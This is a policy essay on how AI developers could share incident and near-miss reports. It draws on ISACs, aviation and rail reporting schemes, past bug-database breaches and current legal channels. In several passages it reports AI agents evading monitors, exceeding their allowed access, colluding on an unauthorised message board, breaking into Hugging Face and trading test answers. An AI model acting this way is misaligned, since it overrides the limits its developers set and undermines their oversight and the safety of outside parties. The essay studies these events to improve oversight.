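In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said that a draft plan was still circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline, describing an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The government does not seem to have announced a launch since.

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing ISACs should do this work instead of a new center. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new center might compete with it for members. But a bank that receives a fake email needs the same help whether AI or a person wrote it, and the bank already has a center to call.

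Andersen said the government wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that the industry would not later build "a separate, parallel group". But the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, already has an information-sharing agreement among its members, and in August 2026 an alliance of technology companies proposed a confidential exchange called SAFE.

The government has also started a narrower scheme, Gold Eagle, which the White House announced in July 2026. It brings AI developers together with the operators of essential services to deal with flaws that AI models find in ordinary software. It checks the reports, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to the people who need them, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it. Gold Eagle could warn a hospital that a model has found a hole in its scheduling software, but it isn't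 meant to collect reports of a model's own misbehaviour. It depends on the 2015 Act too. Industry associations warned that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" if the Act expired, in a letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

In October 2026 President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points out that the task force leaves out CISA, the agency with the most experience running information-sharing exchanges.

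### Which AI incidents suit an ISAC

An ISAC is very well suited to warning about attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Suppose intruders trick an employee of developer A with a fake job offer, get her password and start copying files to a server abroad. If A shares a warning through the ISAC, developer B can block the server and alert its own staff to the fake job offer the same afternoon, without knowing anything about A's model. A may not mind much if B guesses where the warning came from, because B is a likely target too. The 2015 Act was also written for information like the server's address and the intruders' trick.

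Attacks that use an AI model can also suit this kind of warning. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that attackers had used its model in what the company believed was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out with minimal human intervention. If Anthropic blocks such a group, the group may open accounts with another developer, which would want to know what to look for.

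A new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, is a harder case. Jailbreaks often work on several developers' models, so a quick warning is valuable. But the warning has to contain or describe the jailbreak, so leaking it gives other people a working attack. Leaking a criminal's server address doesn't carry that risk. Blocking the jailbreak's exact wording doesn't help for long because attackers can rephrase it, so the other developers may have to retrain a filter, which takes longer than blocking an address. An ISAC could mark such a warning red and send it to a few named people, but they would have to be the people who can change the filter.

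The Act may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Its definition of an indicator includes ways of defeating a security control, and a developer could argue that a model's safeguards are such a control. A plaintiff could answer that a model which explains how to make a poison has not exposed anyone's computer to attack. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make "a good argument" that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would still like Congress to add new ones, for example for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO reported in November 2026 that experts see uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

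ISACs are least suited to reports of a model's own misbehaviour in training. In the earlier invented example of an agent that restarted itself through calendar bookings, other developers have no attacker to block. To use the lesson, they need to know what the agent could reach, what the monitor missed and how the developer found out, but these details also reveal the most about the developer. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that agents' failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". He thinks the most valuable reports would be about agents that test a boundary and fail, and says nobody currently publishes these. Such reports are not urgent, so a steward has time to ask questions and disguise the source.

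This changes once an agent reaches other people's computers. When one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package, an ISAC could have sent out the package's name as soon as Anthropic knew, and companies could have removed it without learning why the model had published it. But an ISAC with only AI developers as members would have warned the wrong people, so it would need a quick way to reach other industries' ISACs.

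A developer also has to notice an incident before it can warn others. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further cases in which agents had escaped their controls. According to CNA, the companies often disclosed these cases weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out.

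## Protecting the collected reports from theft and misuse

A steward's near-miss reports would stay useful to a thief for much longer than an ISAC's warnings, which soon become worthless because attackers change servers and members block the old ones. Suppose four of six developers report that their monitors ignored an agent's calendar entries, as in the invented example of the agent that kept restarting itself. An attacker who broke in once could find the same pattern the steward's analysts look for, and learn that the weakness is common and that nobody has repaired it yet.

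Removing the developers' names protects their reputations but does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker who knows that most developers share a weakness can try it on all of them.

### Three kinds of dangerous content

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a philosophy paper, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the definition includes potential spread, a store of reports can be a hazard before anyone has stolen anything. Reports from AI developers could contain three kinds of hazardous information:

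- *Harmful know-how*, such as instructions for a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model wrote after its safeguards failed. No repair to the model makes these instructions safe.
- *Unrepaired flaws* in models or safeguards, such as a monitor's blind spot. They are dangerous until every developer that has the flaw fixes it.
- *Commercially damaging facts*, such as a customer's name or a delayed release. Their theft mostly hurts the developer, but it could persuade the others to stop reporting.

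One report can contain three kinds of sensitive information. If a customer's chatbot explained how to make a poison, the developer's report might include the explanation, the prompt that got past the filter and the customer's name. The steward could refuse the explanation, accept the prompt only once the filter can block it, and delete the name after asking its questions.

Deleting details from a report does not remove every hazard. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories, distinguishes a *data hazard*, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an *idea hazard*, where the general idea is risky even without details. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing people to something already known. A warning that agents have been evading monitors through office software is an idea hazard, and a published chart showing a sharp rise in such cases is an attention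 hazard. A steward probably has to accept some of both, because a warning that gives developers ideas is likely to give attackers some too.

### What happened to similar stores

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, keeps reports of security flaws in a restricted part of its bug tracker. According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), an intruder had access from at least September 2014, and perhaps from a year earlier. Mozilla discovered this in August 2015. The intruder read 185 private entries, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of these in the released browser. It fixed seven more within 36 days of the intruder reading about them, but the other three stayed open for 131, 157 and 335 days. Mozilla believes the intruder used one of these ten open flaws to attack Firefox users. A known attack through that flaw collected private data from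 visitors to a Russian news site.

Holley, a Firefox developer, writes in *The Right Fix* that the intruder also searched the tracker for one particular class of flaw. The codes that help a steward's analysts search thousands of reports would help a thief search them just as quickly.

Microsoft lost similar information in 2013 but did not tell the public. *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* (Menn, 2017) cites five former employees who said that hackers had broken into a database of critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other software. Microsoft probably fixed the flaws within months. It also studied later attacks on other organisations and found that the attackers had used some of the flaws but could have learned about them elsewhere. Three of the five former employees thought this study had too little data to settle the matter. It relied on automatic reports of software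 crashes, and the most skilled attacks usually don't cause crashes.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could not establish whether an intruder had stolen data from its Chemical Security Assessment Tool. The system held chemical plants' security plans and their analyses of their own vulnerabilities, which makes it perhaps the closest match to a store of developers' failures. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* dates the intrusion to 23–26 January 2024 and says that investigators found no evidence of stolen data. But a notice to Congress, which Grassley (2025) attached to a letter to the agency, says the system was too antiquated for CISA to rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence". CISA had encrypted the personal data but left copies of the keys in the same environment, though it says the intruder could not have seen them. The system also still held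 details of 506,191 people whom the government had vetted for access to the plants, although the vetting had ended six months before the intrusion.

MITRE, which analyses airlines' data for ASIAS, had a break-in that same January. State-backed hackers had access to one of its research networks for three months, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* (2024). MITRE (2024) found no indication that they had reached its core network or its partners' systems, and its statement does not mention ASIAS.

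Both MITRE and CISA specialise in security. MITRE says it had followed the manufacturer's and the government's advice, and CISA had issued an emergency directive about the same equipment four days before the intruder got into CISA's own. A steward with less expertise should not expect to be better at keeping intruders out.

### When the intruder is an AI agent

A steward in 2026 also has to plan for AI intruders, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Anthropic model that published a malicious package. If agents can do this by themselves, many more people can attempt a break-in, because attackers no longer need expertise.

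The developers' own agents are also a risk. Agents have already used an abandoned wiki to trade answers to a test, and an agent trying to get around its monitor would find the reports especially useful because they describe how other agents did it. It could read them without breaking in if an engineer at a member company let it work on his computer while he was logged in to the steward's website, since it would have the same access he does. Members should therefore open detailed reports only on machines that no agent can use, and keep the reports out of their training data.

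### Eight defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to collect less, since thieves can't take customer names from a steward that never asked for them. But collecting less can also make it harder to warn people after a theft. CISA had no contact details for the people it had vetted, so after the break-in it had to ask the chemical plants to warn them. It is also hard to predict which details will matter. The name of the calendar software an agent used might seem a trivial commercial detail until three developers turn out to use the same product.

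If the steward needs names for follow-up questions, it can destroy them once it has the answers, as ASRS does. This makes it harder for a thief to tell which developer had which weakness, but it also keeps the steward from noticing when one developer reports the same failure repeatedly.

The steward could store names, narratives and technical details on separate systems run by different staff, and keep the encryption keys elsewhere, so that a thief would have to break in more than once. Secret sharing protects counts in a similar way. Separating the data would also make it harder for analysts to connect facts about one incident, as ASIAS analysts found in 2009 when they could not match crew reports to flight recordings.

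The steward could also refuse a report until the developer has repaired the flaw. This would probably prevent the most harm, since the flaws that Mozilla had already fixed were of little use to its intruder. Mozilla had to keep unrepaired flaws in its tracker because its engineers used the tracker to fix them, but a steward doesn't fix flaws, so it can wait. The other developers remain exposed in the meantime, though, and they should not have to wait as long as Mozilla's slowest repair took. One Firefox update protects everyone who installs it, but a repair at one developer leaves the others' flaws open. The steward could therefore send members a general warning at once, such as to check that their monitors read everything an agent can write to. It would then take the details only after members have had time to act.

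*Graded access* means showing each reader only as much as that reader needs. The public might see categories of incident, members' safety staff might see generalised accounts, and only the analysts on a case might see the full report. After its breach, Mozilla (2015) reduced the number of people who could see security reports and what each could do. A steward could limit each analyst to one type of incident, so a thief with one analyst's password would get only those reports. But then nobody may see enough to notice connections between incidents. For example, an analyst who reads only about monitor failures won't learn that they began in the same week as a series of attempted thefts.

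Isolating the system from other networks protects it from intruders who have broken into those networks. The former Microsoft employees told Menn that little more than a password had protected the bug database. After the break-in, Microsoft separated the database from the company's network and required two forms of authentication. A steward could also keep full reports on computers with no internet connection. Outside experts would then have to travel to read them, as oil companies' representatives do for SafeOCS, so urgent reports would need a faster route.

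None of this stops an employee from selling what she is allowed to read, so the steward has to vet the people it hires. It could check their finances, ban them from working for developers and seek criminal penalties like those in CIPSEA. ASRS can hire retired pilots, but many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. If the steward turned them all away, its analysts might be trustworthy but misunderstand the reports. It could instead hire them and bar them from joining a developer for a year after they leave, though some good candidates would refuse.

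Finally, the steward should log every query. Mozilla's logs showed exactly which entries the intruder had read and when, so Mozilla could work out which open flaws mattered. Logs can be deleted before anyone knows they are needed. According to anonymous sources in an article republished by Claims Journal (2025), hackers entered the networks of F5, whose equipment directs internet traffic for many large organisations, in late 2023 and then did almost nothing for more than a year. F5 discovered them in August 2025. One source said that companies often stop keeping logs after about a year because of the expense, so intruders who wait can outlast the record of their break-in. A steward should probably keep its logs for several years on a separate system and have somebody check them for odd searches. These checks may discourage analysts from following hunches, which can also look odd.

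### Whether a central store makes theft worse

The European Union faced this argument when it drafted the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to report software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The draft gave manufacturers 24 hours to report. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a real-time database of unrepaired flaws, creating "a tempting target for malicious actors". EFF, a digital rights group that joined 56 experts in making this case, added that governments might use the flaws for their own attacks.

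The EU went ahead, and the reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* published by ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the platform. The European Commission says the national team receiving a report may, in exceptional cases and for security reasons, delay passing it to other countries' teams. It is too early to tell whether the critics were right.

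The reply to the critics is that the same facts are already stored on several companies' networks. Every developer has its own incident records, and its staff discuss them by email, so a thief who can't get into the steward's computers can try a developer's.

Suppose that each of six developers has a 5 percent chance each year of having its incident reports stolen, and that break-ins are independent. If a steward with the same 5 percent risk holds copies of all the reports, each developer's risk nearly doubles, to 9.75 percent. The chance that all six developers' reports are stolen in one year rises far more, from about one in 64 million to slightly more than one in 20. If the steward's risk is only 1 percent, each developer's risk rises to about 6 percent, but the chance that all six developers' reports are stolen is still about one in 100.

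Real break-ins are not independent. MITRE's technology chief said that the hackers who used the flawed equipment in January 2024 had compromised over 1,700 organisations. Six developers that bought the same equipment could all lose their records in the same month, with or without a steward, so the estimate of one in 64 million is far too low.

The added risk of a central copy therefore depends largely on how much more a thief would learn from six developers' reports than from one's. If the developers mostly share the same weaknesses, a thief who robs one of them can try what he finds on the rest, and the central copy adds fairly little risk. Developers also have the most to learn from each other about weaknesses they share. If their weaknesses differ, the central copy is more dangerous and developers would learn less from it. Before building a full store, they could check how much their weaknesses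 overlap by comparing a small sample of repaired flaws.

Members could also hire the same testers to try to break into the steward's systems and their own. If the steward's systems are easier to break into than those of the weakest member, nobody should send it full reports. Members should also measure how quickly they repair a flaw after another member reports it. If sharing cut that time from 200 days to 20, for example, attackers would have 180 fewer days to exploit the flaw at each affected developer, which could easily outweigh a small extra risk of theft. No such figures seem to exist for AI developers yet.

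### What should never enter the store

A steward could adopt this rule: if a stranger could use something straight away to harm people outside the company that reported it, the store should never contain it. The rule excludes:

- instructions for making weapons or attacking computers, including any that a model wrote;
- working jailbreaks and attack code;
- passwords, encryption keys and model weights.

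Adding the source code of monitors and filters would be reasonable, even when they have no known flaws. The hackers who breached F5 took source code as well as information about undisclosed vulnerabilities. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), a notice from the US government's cloud security programme, quotes CISA's warning that the code could help the hackers find more flaws.

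The developer should normally hold this material, since it already has a copy. Biological instructions may be an exception if nobody at the developer can judge how dangerous they are. A government laboratory cleared for such work could then examine them and hold the only other copy. A working jailbreak can go straight to the engineers who will fix the filters at each affected developer, without the steward keeping a copy. If an agent has found a hole in another company's software, that company needs the details to fix it.

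The store can then hold a short entry that says where the rest is:

> Biological safeguard failed in internal testing. Discovered by: staff. Repaired: after nine days. Details: with the developer, reference 0417.

Analysts could still count such failures and see how long repairs take. The steward would have to keep a list matching reference numbers to developers, preferably on a separate system, and so could not destroy these identities as early as the others. It would also have to rely on the developer's description, unless the developer let a vetted expert read the original at the developer's office.

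## Judging whether a scheme prevents accidents

Collecting near-miss reports takes money and staff, and it creates a store of confidential information that others may want to steal. It makes sense only if it prevents accidents, but evaluators cannot count accidents that did not happen. They therefore have to rely on other measures, which can look good even when the scheme achieves little.

### What an evaluator can count

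The simplest measure is the number of reports. Dividing it by the number of workers makes large and small railways easier to compare. But this rate is the same for a depot where one driver files 40 reports and a depot of equal size where 40 drivers file one each, and only the second depot's reports are evidence that the workforce trusts the scheme.

The share of the industry taking part shows whether firms are willing to join, but not how much data they send. In 2013 many of ASIAS's member airlines were not sending it flight recordings.

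An evaluator can also measure the time between a report and the resulting warning. A steward can shorten the average by checking reports less carefully or by concentrating on easy ones, so the slowest cases are worth examining too.

The number of recommendations that firms adopt is a closer measure of whether a scheme prevents accidents. But a steward can raise this number by recommending only what firms already planned to do. Firms may also accept a recommendation and then take years to carry it out, as airlines and the FAA did with the new approaches around high ground.

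Accident rates measure the outcome that matters, but serious accidents are usually too rare to show whether a scheme works. Suppose an industry has a fatal accident every four years on average, or two in the eight years after a steward starts work. Even if the steward has no effect on the risk, there is about a 41 percent chance that the industry will have one accident or none. If the steward halves the risk, there is still about a 26 percent chance of two or more, which would make the scheme look like a failure.

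### When more reports are good news

The number of reports depends on how many close calls happen and what share of them people report. Suppose a railway has 1,000 close calls in a year and its staff report 5 percent of them, or 50. The next year it has 800, but staff trust the scheme more and report 10 percent, or 80. Reports have risen by 60 percent even though the railway has become safer.

To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a second count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as the inspectors' records that BTS used for offshore production valves.

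ASRS has no such count for most of what it receives. The FAA, in its notes for users of the ASRS database, warns that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". One reason is that motivation to report varies widely between parts of the aviation community. Reporters can also be wrong about what happened, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. NASA does not verify reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. And since analysts choose which reports to code in full, a sudden rise in one kind of report may partly reflect what interested them that year.

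The FAA still considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards. One good account of a confusing runway marking is enough reason to inspect the marking, even if nobody knows how many other pilots it has confused.

Surveys can use probability sampling, in which chance decides whom to ask. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that valid conclusions about a whole population require such sampling. But the data from the project that the Council assessed, in which NASA surveyed pilots about safety incidents, were not fit for measuring rates or trends either, as Wood reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (2009). Where recorders or radar can count the events directly, an evaluator should probably prefer them to both reports and surveys.

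### The accident triangle

BTS partly justifies SafeOCS with the safety triangle, also called the accident triangle. It goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. In the 1960s Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, studied about 1.75 million accident reports from nearly 300 companies and arrived at 600 near misses for each serious injury. He got the number of near misses from interviews with workers. Heinrich's original records do not seem to have survived, so nobody can check how he counted the 300 accidents without injuries.

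The ratio also depends on what counts as a near miss. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial aircraft and helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. They came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times. A jet and a helicopter collided there the following month, so the ratio of near misses to collisions could be given as either 15,214 to one or 85 to one.

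The ratio of near misses to accidents matters less than whether they have the same causes. If they do, removing those causes should prevent both. Researchers call this the common cause hypothesis, and it could be true or false whatever the ratio is. An oil rig may have hundreds of slips and dropped tools for every blowout, but repairing the stairs doesn't control the pressure in the well. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, it had gone seven years without an injury that made a worker miss a day of work.

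Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, tested the hypothesis on Dutch trains that had passed signals at danger and found that accidents and near misses had the same patterns of causes. This supports trying to prevent collisions by collecting reports of drivers who run red signals. But both groups of events began with the same mistake, so their causes were likely to be similar. The result is therefore weak evidence that minor injuries can predict a different kind of catastrophe.

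Comparing accidents and near misses by their individual causes may also be too narrow. In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) consider a version of the hypothesis in which similar networks of factors lie behind both. For example, two events might both involve a distracted controller, but only one might involve a route that left no room for distraction.

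A steward can make better use of near-miss reports if it starts from the accidents it most wants to prevent. It can then look for reports that describe the beginning of such an accident and identify what stopped it.

### What the studies found

The best evidence of an effect seems to come from C3RS, the confidential scheme that NASA runs for the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). According to the FRA's *Update from C3RS Lessons Learned Team* (2014), a team of union, management and FRA representatives looks for the root causes of reported events, and the railroad then carries out and reviews corrective actions.

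The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) tried the scheme at four sites. Its *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012) reported the first encouraging result, and its *Another C3RS Site Improves Safety at Midterm* (2013) reported a second. Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads* summarises an FRA study of one of the four railroads. Derailments there fell by about 15 percent, and a survey of employees found improvement in all nine aspects of safety culture the researchers tracked. The researchers concluded that every railroad should adopt such a scheme.

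That seems too strong a conclusion from a before-and-after comparison at one railroad. Traffic may have fallen, or the railroad may have replaced worn track, and a similar railroad without C3RS might have had the same decrease. Even if C3RS caused the whole decrease, it may have done so through the teams that looked for causes, in which case a steward that only published reports would achieve less.

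The evaluators were not fully independent either. Most came from the Volpe Center, which, like the FRA, is part of the Department of Transportation. The final evaluation, *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019), has five authors, one of them an FRA employee.

There seems to be no controlled study showing that confidential reporting reduced accidents in aviation, health care or offshore work. Terrain alarms decreased after the ASIAS study, but the evidence for this is only a before-and-after comparison.

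A railway could run a better test by introducing a scheme at its depots in random order. If 20 depots joined over four years, an evaluator could compare those that had joined with those still waiting, and bad weather or a recession would affect both groups. This would work for minor derailments but not for fatal crashes, which are too rare. The newest C3RS research, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), instead documents how one large railroad set up its pilot and gives the participants advice for strengthening it.

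### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching runway 33 at Reagan National collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, which follows the east bank of the Potomac and crosses the approach to that runway. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), only about 75 feet would have separated a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank from a landing aircraft.

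In March 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced the 15,214 close encounters. FlightGlobal quotes her as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but according to the final report, the number came from radar. Many of the encounters were probably legal and calm, because a helicopter pilot who could see an airliner was allowed to keep clear of it by eye. There were far fewer written reports, and they were kept in several places.

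| Source | What it held for the area around the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic branch, ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic branch, ASIAS |
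| ASRS | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Public |
| FAA database of near midair collisions | 30 of all kinds, January 1987 to March 2021 | Public until 2021, then the FAA's safety branch |
| Army near-miss database | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |
| Airliners' recorders | 78 commands to climb or descend because of a helicopter, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar data in the FAA's risk tool | 15,214 encounters, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic branch, ASIAS, and the public through open-source software |
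| Radar data in the FAA's traffic-flow tool | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA air traffic branch |

Some of these reports probably describe the same events. One ASRS report from April 2024 reads almost like a warning of the crash. A helicopter had passed about 300 feet below an airliner whose pilot never saw it, and controllers had not mentioned it. The pilot suggested better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters flying over the river.

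PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports and belonged to ASIAS, but it could not see the FAA's radar counts. It received ASIAS's figures three to six months late. PSA had noticed that Reagan National was complicated, mostly because of problems on the ground.

ASIAS had found some risk near two bridges, using the commands to climb or descend that airliners' warning systems give pilots. But the system does not give these commands below about 900 feet, so it gave none where landing aircraft crossed Route 4. Comparing airports obscured the risk further. Reagan National looked unremarkable, with 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports.

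The Army knew least, although military aircraft made 79 percent of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport. It did not belong to ASIAS or monitor its helicopters' recorder data for safety. Pilots in the brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash, so anyone judging the brigade by its number of reports would have thought it had no problem. Its safety manager, responsible for five battalions, could spend only half his time on flight safety.

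The risk tool used by the FAA's air traffic branch flagged 874 encounters near the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule, so they did not recognize a pattern in hundreds of permitted encounters in the same place. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, also notes that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. Some staff feared retaliation for raising problems. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, a news report on the NTSB board's meeting, says Price told the board that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad.

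But controllers at the tower had seen the danger years earlier. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Members recalled hearing little from senior managers about why this did not happen. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground and its chart rules did not provide for hotspots in the air. The FAA took Route 4 off the charts after the crash.

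The NTSB now wants the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in each one. Notification could help a good deal, since one helicopter operator changed its procedures once it learned that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' alarms. However, the FAA's air traffic branch already had the data and a proposal from its own controllers, but no one had to accept the proposal or explain in writing why not.

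### A named recipient and a date

One possible test of any steward is whether each warning it sends goes to a named person who has the power to fix the problem and must answer by a set date. That person can refuse, but has to give a reason. If no answer comes, the warning should go to that person's superior.

The controllers' proposal to move Route 4 would have failed this test in 2013. An evaluator could have discovered this long before 2025 without waiting for an accident, which is the test's main advantage over accident rates. Existing schemes meet the test only in part. CIRAS comes close, because its letters go to a particular person at each member company, but nobody has to answer an ASRS alert or SafeOCS's public tables. In 2025 the Army began sending each report to the safety officer of the reporter's unit, who has to respond in some way. That officer may not be able to do much about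 a route that belongs to the FAA, so reports need to go to someone who can.

An agency can answer a safety recommendation without acting on it. In 2016 the NTSB recommended that the FAA use two midair collisions from the previous year as examples in controllers' training. The FAA replied several times over the next six years, sent other training material, and finally wrote that it did not intend to include the collisions. The NTSB closed the recommendation in 2023 as "unacceptable action". Still, the FAA's refusal was on record, so Congress, a union or a journalist could challenge it, whereas the controllers who wanted to move Route 4 did not know why they had failed.

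A steward could also pass the test by sending only warnings that are easy to answer, so the evaluator should read a random sample of reports that never led to a warning and ask whether any of them should have. Demanding an answer to each of 15,214 radar encounters would be pointless, but someone could have been told to say whether, given all of them, Route 4 should stay where it was.

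## Where AI developers report incidents now

In December 2026, an AI developer whose agent had got around its controls could tell a state government, the European Commission, rival developers or US security agencies, or publish its own account. The law required a report only in some serious cases. None of these channels was equivalent to ASRS, the confidential reporting system that pilots use.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Do near misses count? | What stays confidential | What rivals learn |
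|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Rarely | The reports, which are exempt from public records requests | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Rarely | Broadly as in California | An annual report |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Generally not | Trade secrets and other confidential information | Nothing routinely |
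| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Other members | If they fit one of three categories | The exchange, which outsiders cannot see | Whatever a member chooses to share |
| US guidance of October 2026 | One center at NIST and one at the NSA | Yes | No new legal protection | Whatever the developer or the agencies pass on |
| Publication | Everyone | If the company chooses | Whatever the company leaves out | Everything it publishes |

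### What the law requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
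- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm (the law has in mind events such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage);
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only category that can count without any harm. The invented agent that restarted itself through calendar bookings would probably not qualify even in that category. It left its instructions in a place the monitor didn't read, which isn't clearly deception, and exceeding a two-hour limit on a tax-return test hardly shows a catastrophic risk.

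New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened.

In Europe, the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out how they can comply. A company that signs the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates and a final report. The two-day limit is much shorter than California's, but like California's rules, the code mainly covers harm that has already happened.

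An agent's victims may also have to report incidents under cybersecurity law. Cyprus, for instance, requires an early warning within six hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). The article covers a report in which the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, warns that a duty to report has limited value if the team receiving the reports cannot act on them.

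### The Forum's three categories

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. So far the sharing has been among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. What they share has to fit one of three categories:

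- *vulnerabilities*, such as jailbreaks and ways of poisoning a model's training data;
- *threats*, meaning people who might try to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and the methods they use;
- *capabilities of concern*, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computers or act autonomously.

The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. If Anthropic warned the others about a jailbreak, Google could use the warning to train its safeguards, design tests or look for the same attack in its own logs, but not to make a product more attractive. The Forum says it built the legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

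These categories describe flaws, attackers and abilities, so they suit the kind of warning an ISAC shares better than they suit an account of something that went wrong. The developer in the calendar example could report the gap in its monitor as a vulnerability, presumably without mentioning that its own agent had used the gap 11 times or that staff had taken three days to notice. The other members would then know what to fix but not how the failure happened.

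The Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. The Forum gives no examples or numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six contribute. Most may only read what others share, as happened with the US government's system for sharing cyber threats. Developers outside the agreement, such as xAI, get nothing from it unless a member or the Forum publishes the lesson. The Forum plans to bring in more companies and is considering sharing with governments.

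### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 seriously tested these channels. During an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents carried out a hacking campaign that lasted four and a half days and included a break-in to Hugging Face's production systems. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

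Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. So for at least four days, Hugging Face knew about the attack, but OpenAI, the only company with a duty to report it as an AI incident, did not know it had this duty.

California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This fits the law's wording, under which a break-in that injures nobody does not count as a loss of control. One could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI by coordinating in secret, but the officials evidently did not think this was enough to require a report.

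OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But as GovAI points out, the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

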